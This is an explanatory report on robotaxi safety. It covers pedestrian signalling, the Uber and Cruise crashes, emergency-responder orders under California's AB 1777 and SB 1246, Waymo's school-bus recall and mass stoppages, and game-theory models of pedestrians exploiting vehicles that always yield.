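At 30 mph, the car travels another 1.3 metres for every tenth of a second that the software delays braking. If the system spent one more second checking that the object was real, a hard stop would take 35 metres instead of 22. Extra checking can reduce false alarms, but it also lengthens the stretch of road ahead of the car where a person is too close to make it stop in time.

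Speed matters more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Delft car averaged 1.6 m/s, about walking pace, in the simulations with four pedestrians. A car can stop within about a metre at that speed, so the results provide little evidence about a robotaxi at 30 mph.

### How the person knows that it will stop

A pedestrian cannot see the delay before an automated vehicle brakes, its planned deceleration or whether its software has detected her. She also knows little about a human driver's intentions, but people routinely cross in front of cars in ordinary traffic.

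*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports how pedestrians and drivers interacted at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich in November and December 2017. All the sites were on urban roads with a 50 km/h limit. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the driver, and both recorded what they saw from the approach to the far side of the road. Of 989 observations, 701 involved a pedestrian and a vehicle that reached the same space at about the same time.

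Signals were very rare. No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights. Observers saw drivers gesture in 19 of the 475 cases (4%) with data on the driver's hands. Pedestrians gestured in about 6% of cases, but 89% of them looked towards the approaching vehicle and could see its movement. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of drivers slowed for the observed pedestrian and 55% stopped. At another Munich site, where pedestrians did not have priority, none of the 25 drivers slowed for them.

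A questionnaire gave similar results. Immediately after crossing, 144 pedestrians reported which cues they had used. In Leeds and Athens, they relied significantly more on the vehicle, for example its speed and distance, than on the driver, and about half said they had used no information from the driver. The difference was not significant in Munich, but only 14 people answered there.

The study is good evidence that gestures and lights play a small part on roads like these. It is weaker evidence about eye contact, the cue a driverless car most obviously lacks. The team stopped recording eye contact after the pilot because observers could not be certain whether it had happened. When asked, 27% of the pedestrians reported that a driver had made eye contact with them. Lee and colleagues expect more signalling at lower speeds, at short distances and when both sides are waiting for each other.

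A driverless car still gives pedestrians the cue they use most, its motion, and designers can make that cue easier to read. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people crossed sooner when a car slowed early and braked lightly, while harsh braking made them back away. A gentle stop that begins 37 metres away is therefore clearer to the pedestrian as well as more comfortable for the passenger.

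### Displays on the outside of the vehicle

Some designers want to add an external display, often called an eHMI (external human-machine interface), which uses lights, text or sounds to tell people what the vehicle is doing. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025. Researchers still disagree on whether vehicles need such displays.

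Supporters argue that a display can replace eye contact, correct misreadings of the car's motion and convey facts that the motion doesn't show, such as whether the car is driving itself. Critics reply that pedestrians already judge from the motion what the car will do, that a display competes for their attention, and that dozens of incompatible designs would confuse them. According to Tran and colleagues, displays tend to show clear benefits in virtual reality studies, but results are more mixed with physical prototypes and in trials with a hidden human driver. Only ten of the papers dealt with real deployments or tests on the road.

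Companies also differ in how their cars communicate with people on the road. Waymo put a lighted dome on the roof in 2020 to help passengers find their car, and by 2023 the dome also displayed symbols that warn of people crossing and messages to cyclists about opening doors. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement. Regulators have concentrated on marker lamps, such as the turquoise ones Mercedes-Benz has approval to use. A pedestrian can see from these lamps that the software is driving, but not whether it has detected her.

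Reviews agree more on what a display should show. Most recommend that it describe the vehicle's state or intention and not tell people what to do. An instruction to walk is visible to everyone nearby, including a child on the other side of the street who would have to cross in front of a different car.

Lyu and colleagues tested displays with 60 people aged 18 to 27, who watched 50 short videos each and pressed a key when they would have started to cross. The videos showed a two-way road without a crossing or traffic lights. A car approached at 50 km/h and either drove on or, after three seconds, braked at 2.78 m/s² and stopped four metres from the viewer. It appeared in five versions:

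- with a human driver;
- with nobody at the wheel;
- with a text label that identified it as automated;
- with the label and a sensor on the roof;
- with all of these additions and a display in the grille.

The car's motion affected participants' decisions most. When the car did not yield, they waited for it to pass in 92% of trials. When it yielded, they took about 8.6 seconds to decide in each of the four versions without a display and 7.5 seconds with a moving pedestrian icon. They also rated the icon as clearer, giving it 8.7 out of 9, compared with 7.1 to 7.5 for the versions without it. The label and the roof sensor attracted more looks but did not speed up the decision.

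The yielding car stopped eight seconds into the video. On average, people decided just after it had stopped when there was no icon, and one second earlier when there was one. The icon therefore led them to decide while the car was still moving, which improves traffic flow if the car does stop but reduces their safety margin if it does not.

*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, by Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), found a similar shift in an online survey of 153 people. Participants read about a driverless car approaching a zebra crossing without traffic lights and chose what they would do. They then answered again for a car with a text display, a pedestrian silhouette, an external speedometer, an automation label and a loudspeaker. The number who would cross immediately rose from one (0.65%) to 13 (8.50%). The share who would wait for the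 car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%. Almost 80% said the display made them feel safer, while 15% felt less safe.

This survey is weaker evidence than the video experiment. No participants saw a moving car, and all of them answered about the display second, after reading a paragraph explaining what it was for. Marcus and colleagues also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same people gave both sets of answers. The survey shows that people like the idea of a display and expect to act on it, but not that a display would make them safer.

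### When the display is wrong

A car that brakes is already reducing the danger, whereas a car can signal that it will brake and still keep its speed. The display may be faulty, or the software may have detected a different pedestrian and be yielding to her. Even when the signal is accurate, crossing may be unsafe because of other traffic, such as a motorcyclist overtaking on the far side. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge this last problem in their design, which gave pedestrians direct advice.

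People can also misread a display that works properly. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal both for "I am giving way" and for "I will start moving". In the video experiment, the car that did not yield flashed an icon with the letters AV to show that it would keep going. Participants rated its message as clearer than the plain cars', yet slightly more of them crossed in front of it. The increase was small and may be due to chance, but a high clarity rating evidently does not prove that people have understood the message.

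It is not known how often over-trust would injure someone. Tran and colleagues list over-reliance among the risks, but found only 14 papers on malfunctions, misleading signals and similar failures. Neither experiment described here tested a display that contradicted the car's behaviour. Such a fault would most endanger the 13 people in the survey who would cross at once, because they would not wait to see the car slow down. Designers can reduce the risk by lighting the signal only once the car is braking, as in the videos. After repeated encounters, people may come to count on cars yielding, with or without a display.

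### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
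|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
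| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm to the operator; plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time as she walked steadily across the road, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known direction. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane, which would have kept her out of the Volvo's way. The Delft system also tracks unknown objects and predicts their movement.

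The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and braking slightly harder than in a gentle stop would have been enough. From 45 mph, a gentle stop takes 78 metres and a hard one takes 44. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away, and stopping in time would have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed its software to use.

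Uber's design then lengthened the delay. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The Volvo covered almost 19 metres in that second. Uber also did not let the software brake at full strength to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Braking at the limit after a normal half-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 31 mph, which might or might not have saved her.

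The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it, which left the operator as the main protection against a crash.

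Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as possible even when that can only soften the impact. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own assessment, but it is consistent with the distances, which left enough room to stop at that point.

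### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, which also hit her. Luu notes in a summary of the investigation that the robotaxi stopped, then moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived, and Cruise lost its Californian permits because of the crash.

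The main account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the report to examine what Cruise had told officials, and it leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. The report calls the second movement a "pullover maneuver". According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

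By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company did not explain it in its first meetings with regulators. It relied on a video instead, but a poor internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The lawyers did not interview the regulators, so their view of Cruise's intentions rests mainly on its employees and documents, though the dragging itself is not in dispute. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the same report and an accompanying technical study, writes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

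According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the technical study by the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. The car therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually good practice, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if the software has confirmed that nobody is under or against the car. A person who disappears from the sensor data may have walked away or may be lying beneath the bumper, and after a collision the car should stay still as long as someone might be there.

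The car in San Francisco pulled away with the woman under it, after its sensor data had failed to locate her. Keeping it in place would have required a command that tells a stopped vehicle to stay still, which bystanders cannot give. Such a command would have to reach the car before it pulled away and take priority over its sensor data.

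## Orders from police and emergency crews, and complaints from the public

A bystander has no way to tell a stopped robotaxi to stay where it is. Police officers and firefighters have legal authority that bystanders lack, but it only helps if the software recognises their order, a remote worker receives it and carries it out, or the officer moves the car by hand. If none of this works, people can report the failure afterwards and hope that the company changes the software or a regulator makes it do so.

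### Orders at the scene

| Order | What has to work | Who may give it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | The software, or a remote assistant, recognises the gesture and whether it is meant for this car | Police, and others whom the law authorises to direct traffic | The car drives on against the signal, or stays put and blocks the road |
| Crossing guard's sign | The software recognises a small sign that moves with the guard's hand | The guard | The guard depends on the car detecting her or the children as pedestrians |
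| School-bus stop arm | The software recognises the bus, its flashing red lights and the extended arm, and waits until the bus driver withdraws them | The bus driver | The car passes while children may be crossing |
| Cordon | The software treats tape, cones or parked patrol cars as a closed road | Police and fire crews | The car drives into the scene |
| Call to the operator | A worker answers, finds the right car and has a working connection to it | In California, emergency response officials | The car stays where it is until somebody reaches it |
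| Order to leave or avoid an area | The company receives the message and redirects its fleet | In California, emergency response officials | More cars arrive |
| Moving or immobilising the car by hand | Crews can get in, the controls respond and somebody knows how to use them | In California, police and firefighters in an emergency | Crews work around the car or wait for a tow truck |

The meaning of a hand signal can depend on where the car is. Under section 36 of Germany's road traffic regulations, an officer at a junction who stretches one or both arms across the direction of travel orders approaching traffic to stop. A single raised arm means that vehicles that have not reached the junction must wait and vehicles already in it must clear it. The software therefore has to detect the officer, determine her posture and which way she is facing, and determine whether the car has entered the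 junction. Her signals take precedence over traffic lights, so a car that follows a green light against her signal may drive into cross traffic she has just released.

Shi and colleagues mention interpreting other road users' hand gestures as a possible task for remote assistants, who may be able to read gestures that the software cannot. This works only if the car recognises that it needs help, which the Delft prototype could not do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out its current rules for commercial driverless services in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. When a driverless heavy truck has to leave its approved route, these rules require the remote assistant or remote driver to follow directions from first responders and traffic control personnel.

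School buses use more standardized signals. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and must wait until the signals end. Braking only for visible pedestrians is not enough, because the bus can hide a child who is about to cross. The automated vehicle's software also has to distinguish an extended arm from a folded one, sometimes from an angle where the arm is barely visible.

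Cordons are less uniform, since officers may close a street with tape, cones or a patrol car parked across one lane. Human drivers recognize the closure partly from what is happening around it. The news site Legal Reader describes a Waymo that drove into an active police standoff in Los Angeles in late 2025, and another robotaxi in Atlanta that entered a scene where a SWAT team was dealing with an armed person behind a barricade. Braking for people in the road would not have prevented either incident, because the danger came from the vehicle's presence at the scene.

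Crews need instructions to move a car themselves. In California, every operator must have a first responder interaction plan. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the plan has to explain how to deal with the vehicle in emergencies and traffic stops, and how to remove it from the road. Officers use such procedures. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the police trade site *OFFICER.com*, links to a video of a Nashville officer moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

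Before approaching, crews also want to know whether the car is about to drive off. An earlier draft of California's rules required an indicator that first responders could read from outside and that showed when the vehicle would remain stopped. The DMV dropped both requirements after the industry objected, and kept only a light inside the cabin. San Francisco protested, in comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, that the deletions made emergency response more hazardous. The city had a good case, because a firefighter kneeling beside a robotaxi to help an injured person needs to know that it will not move, and the cabin light shows only whether the software is engaged.

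### Whose raised hand counts

Anyone can direct a car that obeys every hand signal. If the car requires proof of authority first, it may ignore a real officer, or a motorist who is waving traffic around a crash before the police arrive.

Uniforms and signs are weak proof of authority because people can copy them. A digital credential would be harder to forge, but every officer and crossing guard would have to carry one, and it would have to work during a power cut. A motorist giving a genuine warning at a crash scene would not have one.

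How much proof the car should demand depends on what the order asks it to do. Let p be the probability that an order is genuine, F the harm from obeying a false order and R the harm from ignoring a real one. Obeying does less expected harm when

p > F/(F + R).

If somebody signals the car to stop at a junction, obeying a false signal delays the passengers a little, but ignoring a real one could kill someone. If ignoring a real signal is 99 times as harmful as obeying a false one, the car should stop whenever the chance that the signal is genuine is above 1%. When somebody waves the car through a red light, obeying a false signal could cause a crash, while ignoring a real one mostly causes delay. If that reverses the ratio of harms, the car should be more than 99% sure that the signal is genuine before it moves.

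The numbers are only illustrative, but they support a design rule that the car should accept orders to stop on little evidence and orders to move only on good evidence. The rule gives strangers less new power than it seems to, because anyone can already stop the car by standing in front of it. Raising a hand is easier and safer for them, though, which makes it easier to misuse. The calculation also applies only where stopping is fairly harmless, which it is not on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.

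A remote worker is most useful when someone orders the car to move. Through the car's cameras, she can see the patrol car, the closed lane and how other drivers are responding, which together are harder to fake than a single gesture. She can also ask questions. Consulting her takes time, though, and doesn't work if the connection fails.

Another solution is to establish authority before the emergency. In California, an official who wants to send orders to clear an area first notifies the company, which has 30 business days to supply the information needed to start. This gives the company a chance to agree on contacts and procedures in advance. The California DMV also makes manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". The certification covers electronic intrusions, but not the problem of using a camera to identify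 whether a person in a reflective vest works for the city.

### What California law requires

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777, is the main law on orders from police and emergency crews to automated vehicles. According to the police news site Police1, the law was a response to incidents in San Francisco in which automated vehicles had disrupted traffic, interfered with emergency crews and caused injuries. The governor signed it in September 2024. Its emergency provisions have applied since 1 July 2026 and cover vehicles that operate without a human operator on board.

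The company must keep a telephone line for emergency response officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device through which an official standing nearby can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds. That worker must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the car has an override system that someone at the scene can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. Vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the voice device and override requirements unless they carry passengers.

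The power to immobilise comes close to the command that was missing in the Cruise crash, but only officials have a legal right to this channel. A bystander who sees someone under the car has no guarantee that the operator will take her call, and 30 seconds may be too long in any case.

Officials can also clear an area with an emergency geofencing message, which names a location that a company's vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet". In that time, a taxi travelling at 30 mph could reach the scene from a mile away. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave after the instruction is sent, and a car that cannot find a way out will remain in the area.

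The DMV's draft rules at first departed from the statute on how long a closure lasts. San Francisco argued, in comments published by SFMTA, that officials should set and extend the duration, because some emergencies close a road for days and others end before the last crew has left. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records two rounds of changes to the proposed text, in December 2025 and January 2026. The rules adopted in April 2026 leave the duration to officials, as the city had asked.

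California's statute requires the person answering the telephone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", whereas the DMV's rules require awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". The DMV's narrower wording fits Waymo's pool of remote agents and is probably the only version that one person could satisfy.

### Tickets without a driver

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has no driver to fine. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. It records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate and confirmation that the automated system was driving. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company must send it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer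 marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then ask for sensor data and video.

A notice carries no automatic fine. Under AB 1777, a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Critics quoted by Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, objected that the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on.

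Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, is less worried about the missing fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he says that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that keeping a count of violations may be enough to motivate it. This seems right, because although a single notice to the DMV covers only one car on one day, fifty notices for the same mistake point to a fault in software that the whole fleet shares.

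The DMV also has new ways to act on such a pattern. Previously, its main option was to suspend or revoke a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department impose targeted restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a person on board. It may impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A regulator is more likely to use a measure that takes robotaxis off some streets at certain hours than one that shuts down the whole service.

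Members of the public can also prompt an official inquiry. The DMV may send a company a "preliminary information notice" after a credible report from a public agency, from a member of the public or on a publicly accessible platform. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer, and the DMV can suspend its permit if it fails to respond. A pedestrian who films a robotaxi running a red light could therefore prompt a notice by reporting the incident or posting the video, though the DMV does not have to send one.

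The officers and pedestrians thus supply evidence for systemic and compliance oversight, which remains the job of the DMV and the company.

### What will change in 2028

Californian law has not required operators to send anyone to a stranded car. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the Cal Cities association of the state's cities, complained that this could leave local emergency personnel to resolve the situation. Cal Cities supported a bill to change this, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028.

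According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will then have to dispatch a "local incident technician" immediately when a car blocks traffic, or when an official or a 911 centre asks for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car or have it towed. If a shared fault immobilises many cars, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where the cars are. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle into neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it stationary until an official decides otherwise.

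The act also adds public traffic-control and parking-enforcement staff to those who can ask for a technician. This may include crossing guards employed by a city, though the text does not mention them.

Cities will be able to sue, and a court may impose up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the dispatch and notification duties. It may also impose up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, so forty such vehicles could cost a company $400,000. The time limit gives the company a reason to station technicians near its cars, but an ambulance could still wait 29 minutes after the request without triggering the larger penalty.

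The legislature found that people who control vehicles remotely or give them remote input should be in the United States, to limit communication delays. But the act's binding text requires this only of remote drivers, so Waymo's overseas assistants could apparently continue their work.

### Germany puts a person in charge

In Germany, section 1f of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle's technical supervisor to deactivate the system without delay when the vehicle or circumstances require it. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the steps needed to make the traffic situation safe.

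In Germany, one identifiable person has a legal duty concerning a stopped car, whereas in California the company must answer the telephone within 30 seconds. The German duty is broader because it exists whether or not anybody calls. However, California's rule is easier to enforce because a city can time the response, while people can disagree about what the German phrase "without delay" requires.

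Neither arrangement has an obvious advantage when hundreds of cars stop together. A German supervisor responsible for many vehicles would have to secure all of them at once, and a Californian call centre would have to answer every caller within the same half-minute. This problem has occurred in California but not in Germany, because Germany's driverless services are still pilot projects.

### From a school-bus camera to a recall

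The longest documented path from an outside observation to a software change began with school buses. On 22 September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign.

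The video reached the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that can investigate vehicle defects and order recalls, and the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October. Much stronger evidence was accumulating in Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on its buses to catch human drivers who passed them illegally. The one video might have shown an unusual case involving an awkward driveway, but by late November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the school year began in August. In one of them, according to the district, a car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

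Waymo updated its software by 17 November, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident, but the district reported that violations continued. The district had no power to order Waymo's cars off the road, so it asked the company to keep them off while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, arguing that its cars already handled school buses better than human drivers did.

In December Waymo filed a voluntary recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. A software recall is a formal declaration to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, and need not bring any car into a workshop. In this case the remedy was the November update, which the cars had already received, so the recall did not change how they drove. The federal investigation probably did more to produce the fix, though Waymo may have been working on one before the agency wrote to it.

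The problem continued after the recall. The school-bus violation mentioned earlier, which followed a remote assistant's mistake, occurred in Austin in January 2026, two months after the update. The software had requested help, as it should in uncertain cases, so a better detector alone would not have fully fixed the problem.

This case had unusually favourable conditions. The rule is clear, the cameras recorded violations automatically, and one institution collected the recordings and had a strong reason to complain. By contrast, a pedestrian whom a robotaxi cuts off at a crossing sees one event, probably has no recording and cannot know whether it happened to others that week.

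California's new rules would give the state a role in a similar case. A company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report the same day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend vehicles subject to an open recall of the automated driving system. This power is useful against a company that declares a defect and keeps operating the affected cars. It would probably do little when a company updates its cars before filing the recall, as happened here.

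### Three failures in the street

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Legal Reader, a secondary source, reports that police officers trained for such situations under Texas rules moved the car without much delay. It does not give the length of the delay or say whether it harmed a patient. It also mentions an earlier case in San Francisco, in which a Cruise vehicle delayed an ambulance carrying a man hit by a bus. The man later died, but investigators concluded that the Cruise vehicle was not at fault.

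In Austin, the remedy worked because only one car was in the way and officers could reach it. In the San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025, by contrast, traffic lights went dark over much of the city and hundreds of Waymo vehicles stood still at junctions. Some blocked emergency vehicles.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that the outage had caused a surge of these requests. When the pool of workers is small, a surge makes cars wait. If 500 cars had asked for help at once, with 70 workers on duty as in the following February, and each answer had taken a minute, the last car would have waited about seven minutes. It might then have had to ask again at the next junction.

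Training officers to move cars by hand helps little on that scale, because the police are already busy at junctions where the traffic lights are out. A geofencing message would have kept more cars from entering the area but could not have freed those already stuck. Under SB 1246, the company would have had to report the location of its stranded cars and send technicians. However, the act excuses remote staff from responding immediately when a wider telecommunications failure has cut off the cars, and a large power cut can cause such a failure.

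The third failure came on 4 July 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Waymo's cars blocked traffic and appeared to stall in large numbers on a key road through the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary that by the end of the fireworks the cars were stuck in travel lanes and had brought traffic to a standstill. He asked for a state framework for major events, more openness towards local agencies and proof, before the company deployed its cars, that it could keep people moving.

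Waymo's contribution to the jam is uncertain, because the roads were already congested and some of the accusations came from Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers. Waymo replied that its service had supported large events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl, and promised to keep working with the city. In the statement Barmann quotes, Waymo does not dispute that the cars stopped, and it does not name a change to prevent this from happening again.

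AB 1777's emergency provisions had been in force for three days, but they may have been of little use. If the city had given notice on 1 July that it wanted to send geofencing messages, the company could lawfully have taken until mid-August to prepare. The California Legislature also defined an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which does not describe a fireworks display on Independence Day. The traffic jam might have qualified once it had formed, but by then the cars could not move, so an order to leave would have come too late. For a planned event, a restriction agreed weeks ahead would make more sense than an emergency order.

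### How fast each channel worked

| Channel | Case | Time until something changed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer moves the car | Austin ambulance | Short; no exact figure | The position of one car |
| Outside evidence and a federal investigation | School buses | Eight weeks from the Atlanta incident to the update | Software across the fleet, though violations continued |
| Company's own review | Blackout | Waymo announced an update within days | How the cars use information about power cuts |
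| Mayor's letter to the state | July 4 | No specific change in Waymo's reply | Nothing documented in the cars' behaviour |
| New state law | SB 1246 | About 30 months from the blackout until its duties apply | On-scene help, notification and penalties |

Direct intervention by an officer was the fastest channel but changed the least. Moving a car solves the problem for one ambulance, and the next car may make the same mistake an hour later. A software update reaches thousands of cars at once, which no campaign to educate human drivers could do, but somebody first has to notice the pattern, find the cause and test a fix.

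Waymo completed its review quickly after the blackout, partly because its own procedure had caused the problem and no one disputed that the cars had stopped. But its announcement of an update is weaker evidence than a tested result. The jam in July suggests that the company had fixed one cause of mass stoppages without removing the general risk. It does not prove that the update failed, because crowds and closed roads pose a different problem from dead traffic lights.

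Better records could speed up the slow channels. Californian operators must now report immobilised vehicles to the DMV every quarter. If this requirement took effect when the department adopted the rules in April, the first report was due on 30 September 2026 and should include the cars that stopped on 4 July. From 2028, the department must also publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer, covering technicians' response times and how companies handled obstructions and requests from emergency officials. A city could then compare its own record of a night like 4 July with the company's without having to persuade the company to share it.

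## The crossing game when the vehicle always yields

A pedestrian can stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, whereas a police officer who signals or calls needs software that recognises her signal or a remote worker who answers her call. If the pedestrian is confident that the vehicle will brake, she can step out just to avoid waiting, creating a danger that did not exist before.

Yielding means slowing or stopping so that another road user can go first. Predictable stopping means yielding so reliably that other people can base their decisions on it. Exploitation means using that predictability to gain an advantage or cause harm, rather than to avert danger.

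Manufacturers have good reasons to build vehicles that yield reliably. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had volunteered to accept liability for collisions involving their automated vehicles. It predicted that this would lead to designs that avoid any contact with pedestrians and cyclists. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help predict how pedestrians will respond to such vehicles.

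### When stepping out pays

Suppose a woman at the kerb sees a car coming. Stepping out saves her T seconds if the car stops. If it doesn't, she suffers a collision that is as bad for her as losing C seconds. Let q be the probability that the car fails to stop. Compared with waiting, stepping out gains her on average

(1 − q)T − qC

seconds, which is positive when

q < T/(T + C).

With T = 10 seconds and C = 1,000,000 seconds (about eleven and a half days), the threshold is roughly 1 in 100,000. If a driver fails to stop 1 time in 1,000, his failure rate is a hundred times the threshold, and the pedestrian would lose an average of 990 seconds by stepping out in front of him. If an automated vehicle fails to stop only 1 time in a million, she gains an average of about nine seconds by stepping out. She therefore waits for the driver but steps out in front of the automated vehicle, even though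 her impatience and fear of injury are the same in both cases.

These failure rates are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on C. If she values avoiding a collision at ten million seconds (about four months), the threshold falls to about 1 in a million and she gains nothing by stepping out. At a billion seconds (32 years), which is closer to the loss of a life, the same vehicle deters her too. C is an average over all possible collisions, including some at low speed, so it is probably well below the value of a life, but a cautious person could still reasonably wait. The formula therefore predicts that more people will step out as vehicles become more reliable, beginning with those who are in a hurry or have little fear of injury, but not that everyone will.

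The pedestrian also cannot measure q. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 82 years at ten a day. She has to estimate q from news reports, watching other people, or a general belief about how software behaves, and her estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

### Crosswalk chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied this reasoning to city planning. His article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in 2016) uses game theory to analyse who yields at crosswalks. He describes crossing the street as "an implicit, instantaneous probability calculation", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

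Adam Millard-Ball's game has one pedestrian and one car. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of the research, he first modelled a car with a human driver, and the pedestrian gave way. She did so because, although American law gives her priority at a crosswalk, the police rarely enforce it, and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. When he replaced the driver with an automated system, the pedestrian claimed her right to cross and the car yielded.

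The result depends on several assumptions, some of which Millard-Ball (2016) states in his summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. He says that pedestrians can cross with impunity provided that sight lines and speeds leave the vehicle enough room to brake. He also assumes that the vehicle obeys traffic law and never becomes distracted. The pedestrian must be able to tell an automated vehicle from an ordinary one, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* also draws from his paper.

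He uses this game to develop a scenario for 2050, when automated vehicles are the norm. Pedestrians cross wherever they like, children play basketball on residential streets, and Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane because the car behind them will not push past. He writes that a passenger's trip would be like driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. Some people would switch to walking or cycling, and the vehicles' disadvantage in city traffic could slow their adoption.

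He expects cars to exploit each other as well. An automated car could cut in front of another because the other will brake. After a Super Bowl, each of 70,000 spectators might have their car circle the block slowly until they came out, which would suit each owner but bring the streets to a standstill.

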